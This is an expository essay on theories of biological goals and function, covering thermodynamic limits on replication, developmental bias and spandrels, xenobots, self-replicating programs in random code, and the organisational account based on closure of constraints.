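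Kolchinsky (2024), in *Thermodynamic dissipation does not bound replicator growth and decay rates*, accepts England's physical framework but argues that the formula with *g* and *d* cannot apply to any real replicator. When he extends the formula to a population of *n* replicators, the minimum, in units of *k*, becomes ln(*g*/*d*) + ln *n*, which rises as the population grows. If *g*/*d* is a million, the minimum is 13.8 for one replicator and 27.6 for a million. The quantity that must exceed this minimum depends only on the chemistry of making one copy and doesn't change with population size, so no replicator can satisfy the formula for every *n*.

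The rate at which each copy reverts rises with the population, so it is a mistake to treat it as constant. In the simplest case, a replicator meets an ingredient and turns it into a second replicator. In the exact reverse, two replicators meet and one turns back into the ingredient. Each replicator has more of these meetings when the population is larger.

Real replicators can die at a constant rate, but they do so by breaking down into waste, which is a different process from turning back into their ingredients. Thermodynamics does not link the speed of this breakdown to the entropy produced by copying. Kolchinsky illustrates this with the observed death rate of *E. coli*, about 5 in 10,000 per generation. Putting that rate into the formula gives a minimum entropy production of 7.6 units for each new bacterium. The actual figure is about 330 billion units, more than 40 billion times higher,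 so the limit is not useful to biologists.

Kolchinsky's impossibility argument does not refute the estimate of six times the minimum, because that estimate uses the probability of reversal directly, without the formula for constant rates. But the estimate does depend on England's assumption that turning back into food is less likely than every link breaking. Both events are so improbable that, as Kolchinsky warns, intuition is a poor guide to which is less likely. The corresponding assumption about RNA can fail. When the by-product of copying is plentiful, RNA can revert at about one unit a minute, whereas water takes about four years to break a link.

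The underlying relation between entropy and irreversibility is on firmer ground. Kolchinsky uses it himself, and *Biology and Nonequilibrium* (2015) derives it again from deterministic dynamics instead of England's random ones. It implies that a process as one-directional as reproduction has to produce entropy. It also applies to a single molecule as much as to a bacterium, so producing that entropy is no sign of having a goal. (The energy cost of reaching a goal is a different question.)

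England notes that someone first has to decide which arrangements of particles count as one bacterium and which as two, because physics alone does not determine what counts as a copy. Like measures of goal-directedness, which depend on the choice of variables, the result depends on this decision but is not subjective.

### Proposed constraints on all life

In *Fundamental Constraints to the Logic of Living Systems*, Solé, Kempes and colleagues (2024) propose constraints on life's use of energy, its information-carrying molecules, its cells, multicellular development, cognition and ecosystems. The palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould had argued that if evolution were run again from the beginning, it would produce entirely different organisms. This seems plausible because there are 20 to the power of 1,000 possible proteins with 1,000 amino acids, far more than the universe could ever produce.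 Solé, Kempes and colleagues reply that many different sequences do the same job, and that every history of life is subject to the same laws of physics and chemistry.

Repair lowers a system's entropy because it turns many possible damaged states into a few working ones. If a repair process takes any of 1,000 equally likely damaged states to a single working state, it lowers the system's entropy by *k* ln(1,000), or about 6.9*k*, where *k* is Boltzmann's constant. The second law of thermodynamics then requires the entropy of the surroundings to rise by more than 6.9*k*. The same reasoning applies to any system that repairs itself or assembles ordered parts from disordered ones, whatever it is made of.

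The other is that a chemical network in a steady state away from equilibrium must contain a cycle. Suppose substance A turns into B at a net rate of 5 units a second, and the amount of each substance stays constant. B must then turn into something else at 5 units a second, and so on, until some of the material returns to a substance earlier in the chain. Solé and colleagues infer, following the biophysicist Harold Morowitz, that every living system must have metabolic cycles. But the simple derivation assumes a closed network, in which every substance is made from another substance in the network. An organism takes in food and gives off waste, so the cycle might run partly through its surroundings, as when plants take up the carbon dioxide that animals breathe out.

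Neither constraint is special to life. Convection cells in heated oil also export entropy and also contain cycles, in their case of moving liquid.

Solé and colleagues infer that heat "very likely" plays the main role in exporting entropy everywhere, because almost all life on Earth exports entropy by releasing heat, and so do planets. In principle, a system can also export entropy by exchanging things other than energy. They also derive from the second law, which applies to each reaction separately, that every reaction that lowers entropy needs a source of energy coupled to it. Biologists have observed that cells in known life meet this need with carriers such as ATP, which free their reactions from direct contact with food or sunlight.

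Solé and colleagues present evidence for the constraints outside thermodynamics and suggest ways towards a theoretical formulation, but they do not derive them. They give weight to cases in which theorists predicted a feature of life before biologists found it, and von Neumann's description is a good example. But the constraints on molecules and cells go further than his argument or Marletto's. Solé and colleagues hold that the molecules that carry information are linear. Marletto's argument requires a recipe made of discrete units, which could perhaps be arranged in a sheet, although a chain is presumably easier to copy. Her argument also requires a vehicle, but not necessarily a cell with a membrane. The proposals about multicellular bodies, cognition and ecosystems concern what life may become later, since a system can reproduce itself without any of these.

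## Design that selection did not produce

Natural selection can spread or eliminate a variant only after it has arisen. The biologist David Houle and his colleagues measured more than 50,000 fly wings and found that mutations commonly produced some shapes and rarely produced others, as Uller reports in *Developmental bias and evolution*. Researchers have found similar patterns in butterfly eyespots and mammalian teeth, and some forms that seem workable never appear.

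An organism's design, meaning organisation that looks suited to some end, depends partly on which variants arise. Some organised systems also do things that selection never favoured in their ancestors. Both facts seem to count against the selected-effect theory, which traces every function to past selection.

### Spandrels and developmental constraint

In *The spandrels of San Marco and the Panglossian paradigm* (1979), Gould and the geneticist Richard Lewontin attacked what they called the adaptationist programme. As they described it, biologists divided an organism into separate traits and proposed an advantage for each. If a trait seemed imperfect, biologists called it a compromise between competing selection pressures, so even imperfection counted as a result of adaptation.

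The title refers to St Mark's Basilica in Venice. A round dome that rests on four arches leaves a tapering triangular space between each arch and the next. The spaces come with the dome, and artists filled them with mosaics that fit so well that a visitor might think the spaces were made to hold them. Gould and Lewontin thought the human chin might be similar. It results from the way two regions of the jaw grow, and may never have had an advantage of its own. Biologists now use "spandrel" for any feature that arose as a by-product.

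Steadman, in *The spandrels of San Marco or rather the pendentives*, gives the spaces their proper architectural name. Dennett objected, more seriously, that builders had other ways of filling the corners and may have chosen this one because it suited mosaics. But the dome still made it necessary to fill the corners somehow. The example shows that a trait's present usefulness is weak evidence that selection produced it for that use.

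Gould and Lewontin wanted biologists to pay more attention to how bodies develop. According to *From developmental constraint to evolvability*, this became a central topic of the 1980s, and three discussion groups at one conference in 1981 considered how cells and development restrict the paths evolution can take. A developmental constraint is a way that an organism's development biases or limits the variants that arise. (Theories of self-maintenance use "constraint" in a different sense.) Adult centipedes, for example, almost always have an odd number of pairs of legs, from 15 to 191. Nobody has found an advantage in odd numbers, which probably occur because the embryo forms many of its segments two at a time.

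*Why call it developmental bias when it is just development?* objects to the words "constraint" and "bias". Both words suggest that variation would go equally in every direction if development did not interfere, but without development there would be no bodies to vary.

### Self-organisation

The theoretical biologist Stuart Kauffman argued that much of the order in living things arises spontaneously, before selection has acted on it. One of his arguments, from 1986, is that a mixture containing enough kinds of molecule is bound to give rise to autocatalytic sets, which are groups of chemicals whose members speed up the reactions that produce other members.

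A simplified version uses chains of two kinds of unit, A and B. There are 2,046 possible chains of up to 10 units and about 2.1 million of up to 20. Suppose each chain has a one-in-a-million chance of catalysing, or speeding up, any given reaction that joins two shorter chains. In a mixture of all the chains of up to 10 units, each reaction has 0.002 catalysts on average, so hardly any reaction has one. In a mixture of all the chains of up to 20 units, the average is 2.1. A chain of 20 units can also be made by a join at any of 19 places, so at least one of the reactions that make it almost certainly has a catalyst. The chains then help to make one another, although nothing has selected any of them.

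This calculation assumes that longer chains are no better or worse as catalysts than shorter ones, and that every kind of chain is present in useful amounts, which seems unlikely in a real pond. Such a mixture also has no obvious way to pass on variations. Kauffman's argument could explain how something arose for selection to act on, but not how it became suited to its surroundings.

Levin and Resnik discuss a related idea about embryos, which Stuart Newman calls inherency. Cells have an inherent tendency to form certain structures, such as the hollow ball of cells in an early embryo, so selection didn't have to assemble those structures piece by piece. Levin and Resnik find this useful but incomplete, because a tendency to form a hollow ball doesn't explain how embryos adjust to disturbances and still reach their normal form.

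### Why simple forms arise more often

Centipede legs and fly wings are special cases. In *Symmetry and simplicity spontaneously emerge from the algorithmic nature of evolution*, Johnston, Dingle and colleagues (2022) propose a much more general bias, in which random mutations produce simple forms far more often than complex ones.

They explain the idea with monkeys at keyboards. If a typewriter has *M* keys, a monkey's chance of typing a particular string of 1,000 digits is 1/*M*¹⁰⁰⁰. Suppose instead that the keyboard belongs to a computer that runs whatever the monkey types. A 21-character instruction to print "01" 500 times also yields 1,000 digits, and the chance of typing it is 1/*M*²¹. A genome is more like the instruction than the printout, because an organism develops from it.

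The mathematical result is an upper limit on the probability *P* that a randomly chosen genome produces a given form:

*P* ≤ 2^(−*aK* − *b*).

*K* is the complexity of the form, roughly the length of its shortest description, and *a* and *b* are constants that depend on the system. If *a* = 1 and *b* = 0, a form with *K* = 10 has a probability of at most 1 in 1,024, and a form with *K* = 20 has a probability of at most 1 in 1,048,576, which is 1,024 times lower. The effect is weaker if *a* is smaller. With *a* = 0.75, the value Johnston and colleagues use to illustrate their protein data, ten extra units of complexity lower the limit about 181-fold. The formula sets only a maximum, so a simple form can still be rare.

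Many proteins join into larger complexes. Johnston and colleagues measured a complex's complexity by the number of kinds of binding surface it needs. A ring of six identical proteins needs only two kinds, which fit together. A ring of six different proteins, each binding only to its own two neighbours, needs twelve, and mutations have to produce all of them. In a set of 34,287 known complexes, the most common structures needed few kinds of surface and were highly symmetric.

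Symmetry might be useful to cells, so Johnston and colleagues tested the explanation in a simulation where symmetry gave no advantage. Square tiles stuck together according to rules in a simulated genome, and selection favoured shapes made of 16 tiles. All 13,079,255 possible 16-tile shapes were equally fit. Only 17 of them, about one in a million, belong to the two most symmetric classes, yet these 17 made up about 30 per cent of the shapes that evolved. Selection explains the number of tiles but not the frequent symmetry, which biased variation explains.

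RNA provides evidence from nature. A molecule 30 units long can fold into about 3 million patterns, of which a database of natural RNA contained 17,603. Johnston and colleagues estimated how often random sequences would produce each pattern. Patterns common among random sequences were generally common in nature too, with a correlation of 0.71. For the broad shapes of molecules 100 units long, the correlation was 0.92. Usefulness seems unlikely to explain the match, because random sequences have no history of selection.

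The same bias appeared in a model of the yeast cell cycle with 156 adjustable chemical parameters. Among 5 million random settings, the simplest rhythm was also the most common, and real yeast has that rhythm. This result is suggestive rather than conclusive, because it is a single example and the cell cycle has a complicated evolutionary history.

Biased variation can matter even when selection also acts. Suppose a symmetric form arises once in 1,000 generations and a slightly better asymmetric one arises once in a billion. The population will probably have settled on the symmetric form long before the better one appears. But Johnston and colleagues expect the bias to be weak in traits that depend on small effects of many genes, where variation is spread more evenly in all directions.

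Whole bodies are harder to study than molecules. In *Bias in the arrival of variation can dominate over natural selection*, Martin, Camargo and Louis examined biomorphs, the branching figures that Dawkins invented to show how much selection can achieve. Mutations produced some biomorphs many orders of magnitude more often than others, with a strong bias toward simple ones. But biomorphs are a toy model of development, and Martin and colleagues acknowledge that clear evidence will be harder to find in real embryos.

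### Organisms that change how selection acts on them

Organisms also affect which variants are useful. Lewontin argued that they partly make the environments they adapt to, which biologists now call niche construction. A beaver that builds a dam creates a pond, where swimming well matters more than it did beside the stream. The pond may outlast the beaver, so the beaver's offspring inherit the new conditions along with its genes.

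New behaviour can have the same effect. When people began to keep cattle and drink milk, few adults could digest lactose, the sugar in milk. Genetic variants that allowed adults to digest it later became common in several dairying populations. Selection spread these variants, but only because people had already taken up dairying.

An adaptationist can reply that selection produced the beaver's dam-building. That is probably right, and it makes dam-building one stage in a longer history of selection. The reply works less well for dairying, which people invented and taught to one another. Selection presumably explains their ability to learn, but not why they used it to keep cattle. If they kept cattle to get milk, then a goal helped to cause the selection, whereas a historical account normally explains goals by earlier selection.

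### Frog cells that gather other frog cells

In all these cases, selection still acted on the organisms. Xenobots, small moving bodies built from frog cells, can do something that selection never favoured in any frog. Kriegman, Blackiston and colleagues (2021), in *Kinematic self-replication in reconfigurable organisms*, took cells from early frog embryos without altering their genes and left them in salt water. Over five days, about 3,000 cells would stick together in a ball and grow cilia, tiny beating hairs that drove the ball through the water.

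Kriegman and colleagues then placed 12 of these balls in a dish six centimetres across, among about 60,000 loose cells. As the balls swam, they pushed some of these cells into piles. Piles of at least 50 cells could grow into new swimming balls, again over five days. No offspring formed in dishes of loose cells without any balls.

The balls stopped replicating after one generation of offspring in four trials and after two in a fifth. Each generation was smaller and less numerous than the last. To find a better shape, Kriegman and colleagues used an evolutionary algorithm. It started with 16 random shapes, simulated a swarm of each, and repeatedly copied and altered the shapes that replicated for the most generations. The best design they could build was a C, whose opening caught loose cells. In three trials, C-shaped xenobots produced two, three and four generations, though a fungal infection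 cut short the trial with two.

Only the ball-shaped xenobots replicated without having been selected for it. Selection did produce the C shape, although it took place in a computer and the researchers chose the criterion. The C-shaped xenobots had ball-shaped offspring, so they did not pass on the improvement.

A xenobot passes on very little to its offspring. The offspring get their cells and genes from the frog embryos that supplied the loose cells, and the experimenters had to move the offspring to a fresh dish before they could replicate. Kriegman and colleagues point out that nothing in a xenobot clearly corresponds to the parts of von Neumann's machine. Selection among xenobots would therefore have almost no inherited differences to act on.

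### Replicators in a soup of random code

Agüera y Arcas, Alakuijala and colleagues (2024), in *Computational Life*, looked for replication in computer code, which, unlike frog cells, had no living ancestors. In Tierra, one of the best-known earlier experiments, the biologist Thomas Ray wrote the first replicator himself. *Self-replication and Computational Universality* (2025) mentions that John Koza had found self-replicating programs by random search. The 2024 experiment instead let programs rewrite one another.

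The experiment began with a "soup" of 131,072 programs, each made of 64 random bytes. Only 10 of the 256 possible byte values were instructions. In each round, the computer paired programs at random, joined each pair end to end, ran the result and split it back into two programs. The instructions could copy or change bytes anywhere in the joined pair, so a program could alter both itself and its partner. There was no fitness function, meaning the computer did not score programs or reward them for copying.

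In 40 per cent of 1,000 runs, self-replicating programs took over the soup within 16,000 rounds. In the simplest case, a replicator S ran alongside another program F and overwrote it:

S + F → 2S.

This is like an autocatalytic set with one member. Takeovers were about as frequent when Agüera y Arcas and colleagues switched off random mutation. Only 3 in 1,000 runs had a takeover in the first 128 rounds, so the initial random code can have contained few replicators. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues concluded that replicators arose mostly because programs modified themselves and one another.

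Some of the same researchers have since revised this conclusion. The 2024 experiment could detect replicators only once they had taken over. In *BFF*, a paper named after the programming language, Knierim, Versari and colleagues (2026) tested for replicators directly. They ran a program for five rounds alongside random partners and checked how much of it survived. They then compared the soup with a computer that generated random programs.

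| Method | Average number of programs tested before the first replicator |
| --- | --- |
| Programs interacting in a soup | 5 million |
| Random programs, all bytes equally likely | 29 million |
| Random programs, half of the bytes instructions | 450,000 |
| The same, with the value 64 added to the instructions | 94,000 |

The value 64 makes it easier for a program to start reading and writing exactly one program's length apart, which an exact copy requires.

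So interaction is somewhat useful for finding replicators, but not especially powerful. The faster random searches depended on researchers who knew which bytes would help. But when Knierim and colleagues started with random programs and changed about one byte in 100 each round, with all values equally likely, the search took 440 million programs. Interaction has a clearer role in spreading replicators, since a program that never meets another cannot overwrite it. When Knierim and colleagues prevented programs from assembling longer pieces of code from separately copied ones, replicators still arose but did not take over.

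Whether replicators arise also depends on the programming language. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues tried SUBLEQ, a language with a single instruction, in which the shortest replicator they could write was 60 bytes long. For a modified version, they wrote one of 25 bytes. No replicators arose in either version over billions of executions, although one they added by hand often took over. In a version of the language Forth, a single byte can copy itself, and replicators took over almost every run within 1,000 rounds. If all values are equally likely, each extra byte makes a particular sequence 256 times less likely to arise by chance. Simple protein complexes are favoured for the same reason. However, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues doubt that a replicator's length is the only factor.

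Selection can occur without a fitness function, even when nobody specifies what to select for. Once replicators exist, they compete for space, and those that copy themselves more reliably displace the others. In a related experiment with a simulated Z80 computer chip, the first replicators copied themselves by a roundabout method, and later ones that used the chip's memory-copying instructions usually replaced them, an improvement that selection can explain.

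### What selection still explains

An adaptationist can accept all these findings and still say that selection explains what most needs explaining. Suppose an eye requires 20 improvements, and each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of arising in any generation. The chance that all 20 arise in the same generation is 1 in 10⁶⁰. If each is useful by itself and selection keeps it once it arises, all 20 take about 20,000 generations.

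Self-organisation and biased variation do not accumulate improvements in this way. They produce certain forms whether or not those forms are useful. A fish's eye has a nearly spherical lens, which compensates for how little the surface of the eye bends light under water. Physics and development limit the lenses that can arise, but they do not explain why the lens suits the conditions in which the fish lives. Selection is the only known natural explanation for a complicated structure that fits its environment this closely.

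Much of the frog cells' design also came from selection. Their cilia, their tendency to stick together and the food stores that keep them alive all evolved in frogs. Kriegman and colleagues put these parts in a new situation, where they had a new effect. This was a discovery about what cells can do, but the complicated parts did not arise without selection. The programs in the soup have no evolutionary history, but their replicators are very simple, and researchers supplied a language that already had instructions for copying.

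Development evolves, so selection could have shaped its bias towards producing some variants rather than others. Houle's group found that, over about 40 million years, the wings of fly species have diverged most in the ways that mutations commonly alter them. Mutation may have influenced the direction in which the wings evolved, but selection may also have shaped both the wings and the way they vary.

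This last reply does not work for every bias. RNA folds according to chemistry, which selection cannot change, and random sequences that no organism has carried also tend to fold into the same simple patterns. The simulated tiles had no evolved system of development either. Some biases therefore seem to be older than selection, while others may be its products, and the case of the fly wings is still disputed.

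### Shaping a design and giving it a function

If the critics of adaptationism are right about all of these cases, selection is only one of several causes of design. It does not follow that functions depend on anything other than selection, because what gave a thing its form need not be what makes one of its effects its function. A river may have shaped the stone that someone uses as a doorstop, but the stone's function comes from the person who keeps it by the door.

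Haemoglobin, which carries oxygen in the blood, is a symmetric complex of four proteins, and biased variation may explain its symmetry. On the selected-effect theory, its function is still to carry oxygen, because doing so helped the organisms that had it leave more descendants. The symmetry itself has no function unless it also helped, and the same applies to spandrels, which are by-products of other traits. The theory does not require selection to have created the variants that it later preserved.

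Even if every function depends on past selection, selection may not have produced most of the organisation in living things. An organ's function could come entirely from selection while much of its structure came from chemistry and development.

To refute the selected-effect theory, a critic needs a case of something that has a function but no history of selection. The Swampman thought experiment is meant to provide such a case. Xenobots are real, and their habit of gathering cells into piles has no such history, but it isn't clear that the habit has a function. If a ball of frog cells swam around without making piles, there would be little reason to call it malfunctioning. A critic who disagrees needs to explain how the piles benefit the xenobot that makes them, since it runs out of stored energy and falls apart within about two weeks whether or not it makes any.

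## Goals as self-maintenance: the organisational account

On the organisational account, an activity benefits a system if it helps keep the system in existence. Making piles of cells does not help a xenobot live longer, so it has no function on this account. But Swampman's heartbeat keeps him alive, so his heart has a function even though it has no history of selection.

According to the organisational account, an organism's basic goal is its own continued existence, because its activity produces the conditions that the activity depends on. The organism does things that keep it alive, and it has to be alive to do them. A bacterium's more specific goals, such as reaching sugar, derive from this basic goal.

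### From Kant to the organisational account

Kant called an organism a natural purpose, meaning that it is in some sense both cause and effect of itself. Its parts produce one another. A tree, in his example, grows leaves that in turn keep the tree alive. In a watch, one wheel moves another but does not make or repair it. The wheels do depend on the whole watch, but through a plan in the mind of the watchmaker who shaped them. Kant denied that anyone would ever explain even a blade of grass by mechanical laws alone.

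In *The Phenomenon of Life* (1966), the philosopher Hans Jonas treated the purposes of organisms as real and connected them with metabolism. Unlike a stone, which lasts without doing anything and consists of the same matter throughout, an organism constantly replaces its matter. It remains the same organism because of its form, which it keeps only by taking in more matter.

The biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela described the cell as autopoietic, or self-producing. Its reactions make the components that carry them out and the membrane that holds those components together. Maturana and Varela at first denied that such a system has purposes. Varela later changed his mind, and in a 2002 paper he and Andreas Weber drew on Kant and Jonas to argue that self-production gives organisms purposes of their own.

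Mossio, Saborido and Moreno (2009), in *An Organizational Account of Biological Functions*, developed this line of thought into a theory of functions. On their theory, a trait of a system has a function if:

- the trait contributes to maintaining the system's organisation;
- that organisation produces or maintains the trait;
- the system is differentiated, meaning that its parts contribute in different ways.

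A heart meets these conditions because it pumps blood to the whole body, including its own muscle, which could not last without that blood. Its pumping helps explain why the heart is still there, as Wright's formula requires, but the explanation refers to this animal's life, not to its ancestors.

Mossio and colleagues wanted to avoid a weakness in earlier theories that also relied on present effects. In 1987 John Bigelow and Robert Pargetter had proposed that a trait has a function when it gives its owner a propensity to survive. Peter McLaughlin objected that almost any effect would help in some possible situation, so every trait would have an endless list of functions. The sound of a heartbeat, for instance, would help a patient whose doctor was listening for a faulty valve. The organisational theory instead bases a trait's function on what it contributes to the organisation that maintains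 it. In most animals, the sound of the heartbeat contributes nothing to that organisation.

Mossio and Leonardo Bich applied the theory to goals in 2017, identifying an organism's goal with its own existence.

### Constraints and closure

A candle flame also keeps itself going, so self-maintenance alone would give goals to flames. Maël Montévil and Mossio proposed a stricter condition in 2015, closure of constraints, which Cuciniello (2026), in *What teleology (if any) does the Organisational Approach naturalise?*, treats as the core of the account. It rests on a distinction between processes, which are physical or chemical changes, and the constraints that channel them. A structure is a constraint on a process, over a given time scale, if:

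- it makes a difference to how the process goes;
- the features that make this difference stay the same while the process takes place.

The time scale matters because the same thing can be a constraint over a short period and the product of a process over a longer one. Suppose an enzyme takes a thousandth of a second to convert a molecule of sugar, and a tenth of the cell's enzymes break down every hour. The chance that an enzyme breaks down during a single reaction is about 1 in 34 million, so the enzyme is a constraint on that time scale. The sugar is not a constraint, because the reaction uses it up. Over a day, nearly all the enzymes break down and the cell has to replace them.

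One constraint depends on another if the other channels a process that produces or maintains it. A set of constraints is closed if, for every constraint in the set:

- it depends on at least one other constraint in the set;
- at least one other constraint in the set depends on it.

A much simplified cell, in which "enzymes" includes all the machinery for making proteins, meets both conditions:

| Constraint | What it does | What it depends on |
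| --- | --- | --- |
| Membrane | Stops molecules drifting away | Enzymes, which make its lipids |
| Transporters | Let nutrients in through the membrane | Enzymes, which make them, and the membrane, which holds them in place |
| Enzymes | Turn nutrients into lipids and proteins | Transporters, which supply nutrients, and the membrane, which keeps the enzymes together |

If something blocks the transporters, the cell soon runs out of material for new enzymes. A tenth of the enzymes break down every hour, so only about 8 per cent remain after a day. With too few enzymes to repair it, the membrane eventually breaks down and can no longer hold the transporters.

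On the organisational account, the transporters take in nutrients in order to keep the cell going. The transporters at work now exist partly as a result of what earlier transporters took in, so this does not require backward causation. The account also supplies a norm by which a transporter that lets nutrients leak out is failing, because the cell's existence depends on keeping them in. If the cell also has flagella that carry it towards sugar, and uses the sugar to make more flagella, reaching sugar is a goal of the cell's own. A torpedo has no such goal, because steering towards a ship does not build or repair its steering gear.

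The two conditions do not settle where one system ends and another begins. Two bacteria side by side contain six constraints that together meet both conditions, but they are not a single organism. Requiring that no smaller group within the set be closed would exclude the pair, but it might also exclude animals, whose cells are arguably closed themselves. Cuciniello also mentions a requirement that the constraints be integrated, so that each supports the working of others. Whether constraints are integrated enough to form one system is presumably a matter of degree.

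### The flame and the water cycle

A candle flame melts wax, which rises through the wick, turns to vapour and burns, and the burning keeps the flame hot. But the flame uses up the wick and the candle and makes neither. Closure requires at least two constraints, and the flame maintains only one, its pattern of heat.

The water cycle has many stages but arguably no constraints of its own. Water evaporates from the sea, forms clouds, falls as rain and runs back to the sea. Vapour, cloud and rain are the same water in different states. The changes between them are channelled mainly by sunlight, gravity and the shape of the land, and the cycle does not produce the first two. Mossio and Bich therefore distinguish a cycle, in which processes merely follow one another in a circle, from closure, in which matter flows through structures and also rebuilds them.

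Babcock doubts that this distinction rules out goals in non-living nature. Mossio and Bich leave open whether some dissipative structures help maintain themselves. They accept that any that do are teleological, though in a radically different way from organisms, because they are simple, lack closure and depend mainly on outside conditions. Babcock replies that a system then does not need closure to be teleological. In a hurricane, warm, moist air rises and lowers the pressure beneath it, and hurricanes form and move in fairly regular ways. He counts them as goal-directed to a low degree, as he would expect from field theory. He also suspects that the search for a sharp boundary owes more to a nineteenth-century intuition about life than to the idea of a goal.

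Defenders can avoid this result by withdrawing the concession and requiring closure for any goal. They must then explain why closure matters, since a flame maintains itself without it. One possible reason is that norms need differentiated parts. A transporter can leak while the membrane and enzymes still work, so one part of the cell can fail to support the others. A flame can flicker or go out, but it has no part that can work badly while the others work well.

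This reply depends on a flame having only one constraint. But the hot gas above a candle rises and draws in fresh air, which keeps the flame burning. If the hot region and the air current count as separate constraints, each helps to maintain the other, and both last much longer than any one molecule takes to pass through them. A defender can answer that they are two aspects of a single pattern, whereas a cell makes its enzymes and transporters as separate molecules. That seems right, but excluding the flame requires a rule for counting constraints, and the definition of closure does not include one.

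Garson has objected that the account is too liberal even within biology. A panic disorder contributes to its own persistence, perhaps because the fear of another attack helps bring one on, so on this account it seems to have a function. Mossio and colleagues can reply that a functional trait must help maintain the organism, not just itself. This reply works for panic disorder as long as nothing the person needs depends on the disorder.

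### What remains of the tie to life

Closure, as defined, doesn't require any particular material, so a factory would satisfy the definition if its machines made one another's parts from raw materials and would wear out if they stopped. Mossio and Bich allow that ecosystems and groups of organisms might qualify. In his theory of autogenesis, Terrence Deacon proposes a molecular system that is far simpler than a cell but has some of the same circularity.

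On this account, whether only living things have goals depends on what "living" means. If closure is what makes something alive, then only living things have goals, but the self-building factory would count as alive, and nothing would be ruled out because of the material it is made of. If life also requires cells or inherited genes, the factory would have goals without being alive. In both cases, organisms have goals because of how their parts depend on one another, and biology is relevant because organisms are the only clear examples so far.

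The condition is still hard to meet. A robot that returns to its charging station when its battery is low acts to keep itself running, but other machines made its motors and people will replace them when they wear out. Some theorists add that a system must be precarious, meaning that it perishes if it stops producing its parts.

### Can a whole act on its own parts?

Kant's phrase "cause and effect of itself" suggests that an organism as a whole acts on its parts. Cuciniello, DiFrisco and Gawne (2025) argue that such claims are confused, because particular parts always do the controlling. Certain neurons help an animal escape a predator, and certain genes and proteins time the division of a yeast cell. Saying that the whole system controls these things identifies no further cause.

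The philosopher Thomas Teufel gives a more abstract version of the problem. Suppose an organism changes its parts on Monday, and the changed parts make up the organism on Tuesday. If an organism is just the sum of its parts, Tuesday's organism is a different thing, so nothing has caused itself. If Tuesday's organism is the same thing, it is a cause of its own causes. Avoiding both results would require defining the organism as something other than the sum of its parts, which Teufel thinks no natural account can do.

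Cuciniello answers that the organisation stays the same while the material changes. Transporters continue to bring in material for enzymes, and enzymes continue to make transporters, even as individual molecules are replaced. The "whole" is this network of relations, which affects each part by determining what the part has to work with. Potter and Mitchell (2022), in *Naturalising Agent Causation*, similarly describe life as a pattern that persists while an organism replaces its atoms. They argue that this undermines attempts to attribute an organism's actions to particular components, since the components work only as parts of the pattern.

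That conclusion goes too far. An enzyme needs the rest of the cell but can still be the part that controls a given reaction, just as a steering wheel controls a car's direction even though the car also needs an engine. Cuciniello cites another work in which Potter and Mitchell themselves say that mutual dependence among parts is not enough for agency. The organisational account does not need the stronger claim. It does not treat the whole as a further cause alongside the parts, and DiFrisco and Gawne allow that the account may be a defensible form of holism.

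The drawback of this defence is that it makes self-causation rather ordinary. A cell makes parts that will be related to each other tomorrow as its parts are today, and a biologist could describe every step without mentioning a goal.

### Goals that do not preserve the individual

If an organism's goal is its own existence, many of its activities seem to aim at the wrong thing. Fulda gives the example of an animal that tries to catch an insect and fails, which means it has missed a goal but will not die. Organisms also survive in poor health, functioning below their best. Fulda objects that a norm based on existence cannot account for this, because a system either exists or does not.

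Defenders can say that an activity only has to contribute to survival, and that one missed meal is a missed contribution. Similarly, each of a person's two kidneys contributes to survival, even though someone who loses one usually survives because the other grows and does more of the work. This answers the case of the insect. It is less clear that the account can explain what is wrong with an organism in a worse but stable condition. Cuciniello discusses a goat born with two legs that manages to live. On the selected-effect theory the goat is defective, because selection favoured four legs. If the only norm is to be viable, the goat meets it as well as any other goat, even if it is less well adapted. Some biologists would welcome this result, since it allows an organism to live successfully in an unusual way, but it means the account counts fewer conditions as malfunctions than most doctors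 would.

Reproduction is a harder case. A Pacific salmon swims upstream, spawns and dies, though it might have lived longer at sea. Craig Delancey proposed treating functions that serve the next generation separately from those that serve the individual. Saborido, Mossio and Moreno instead extended the idea of self-maintenance across generations. Parents produce offspring with the same organisation, including the organs that will produce the next offspring. On their view, the series of parents and offspring is a system that maintains itself, and spawning contributes to its maintenance.

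This reply keeps a single theory, but it seems to make spawning a goal of the lineage rather than of the salmon, because the organisation that benefits outlives the salmon. It also comes close to the selected-effect theory, because it explains a salmon's reproductive organs by what such organs did in its ancestors. In 2016 Marc Artiga and Manolo Martínez argued that the organisational account of function is itself historical.

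Some self-sacrifice fits the extended version. A honeybee usually dies after stinging a mammal, and has no offspring, but her colony survives and raises more workers. If the colony has closure, the sting helps maintain it. A person who drowns while rescuing a stranger does not maintain any system of this kind. A defender of the account could say that people acquire further goals through thought and culture, but then self-maintenance is not the source of every goal.

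### Development

Montévil and Mossio describe closure over a period long enough for every constraint to act, and ignore the order of events within it, so they do not have to say whether enzymes or transporters came first. But this works only if the network of constraints stays the same throughout the period, and in a developing organism it changes.

Cuciniello distinguishes two versions of the organisational account by how they treat change. In the minimal model, an organism's goal is to keep certain relations between its constraints the same, and other things change only to preserve those relations. For example, the bacterium *E. coli* stays alive when the available sugar changes by making different enzymes. Cuciniello thinks the minimal model gives a natural account of goals, but one that covers only physiology.

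A tadpole shows what it leaves out. As it turns into a frog, its body breaks down its gills and tail and builds lungs and legs. If the tadpole's goal were to preserve its organisation, its own regulatory systems would be working against it. The regulative model, which Bich has developed, treats such changes as part of what an organism aims at. Bich and Derek Skillings argue that a tadpole is not an intermediate stage on the way to a frog. At every stage the animal maintains itself, and it develops when its regulatory systems change which functions it has. What connects the tadpole to the frog is organisational continuity, an unbroken causal process linking one closed organisation to the next, even if no particular structure or function survives. (DiFrisco, the critic of agency, proposed this idea together with Mossio.)

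Laura Nuño de la Rosa had already objected that early embryos do not maintain themselves as wholes. During a fertilised egg's first divisions, events inside each cell largely determine what happens, and the embryo can still split into twins. Bich and Skillings reply that development begins only when the cells have formed one integrated organism, and that the earlier divisions are a single cell reproducing. Their reply is consistent, but few embryologists would say that development starts so late.

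Tiago Rama objects that an organism's needs at one stage do not explain why it moves on to the next. Tadpoles without a working thyroid gland are evidence for this, because they do not turn into frogs but can go on living and grow unusually large. A tadpole that aimed only to continue existing would therefore have no reason to undergo metamorphosis. Rama concludes that development needs its own theory, in which goals can lie in the future and need not be fixed in advance.

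Cuciniello's main worry about the regulative model is where regulatory systems get their goals. In the minimal model, the present organisation determines what each part should do. A regulator that can replace that organisation must follow some other standard, and supporters of the account often say that this standard evolved. But then the regulator's goals seem to come from natural selection, and Cuciniello doubts that such goals are intrinsic. Cuciniello tentatively suggests that goals belong partly to the lineage, whose evolution organisms help to direct through their activity.

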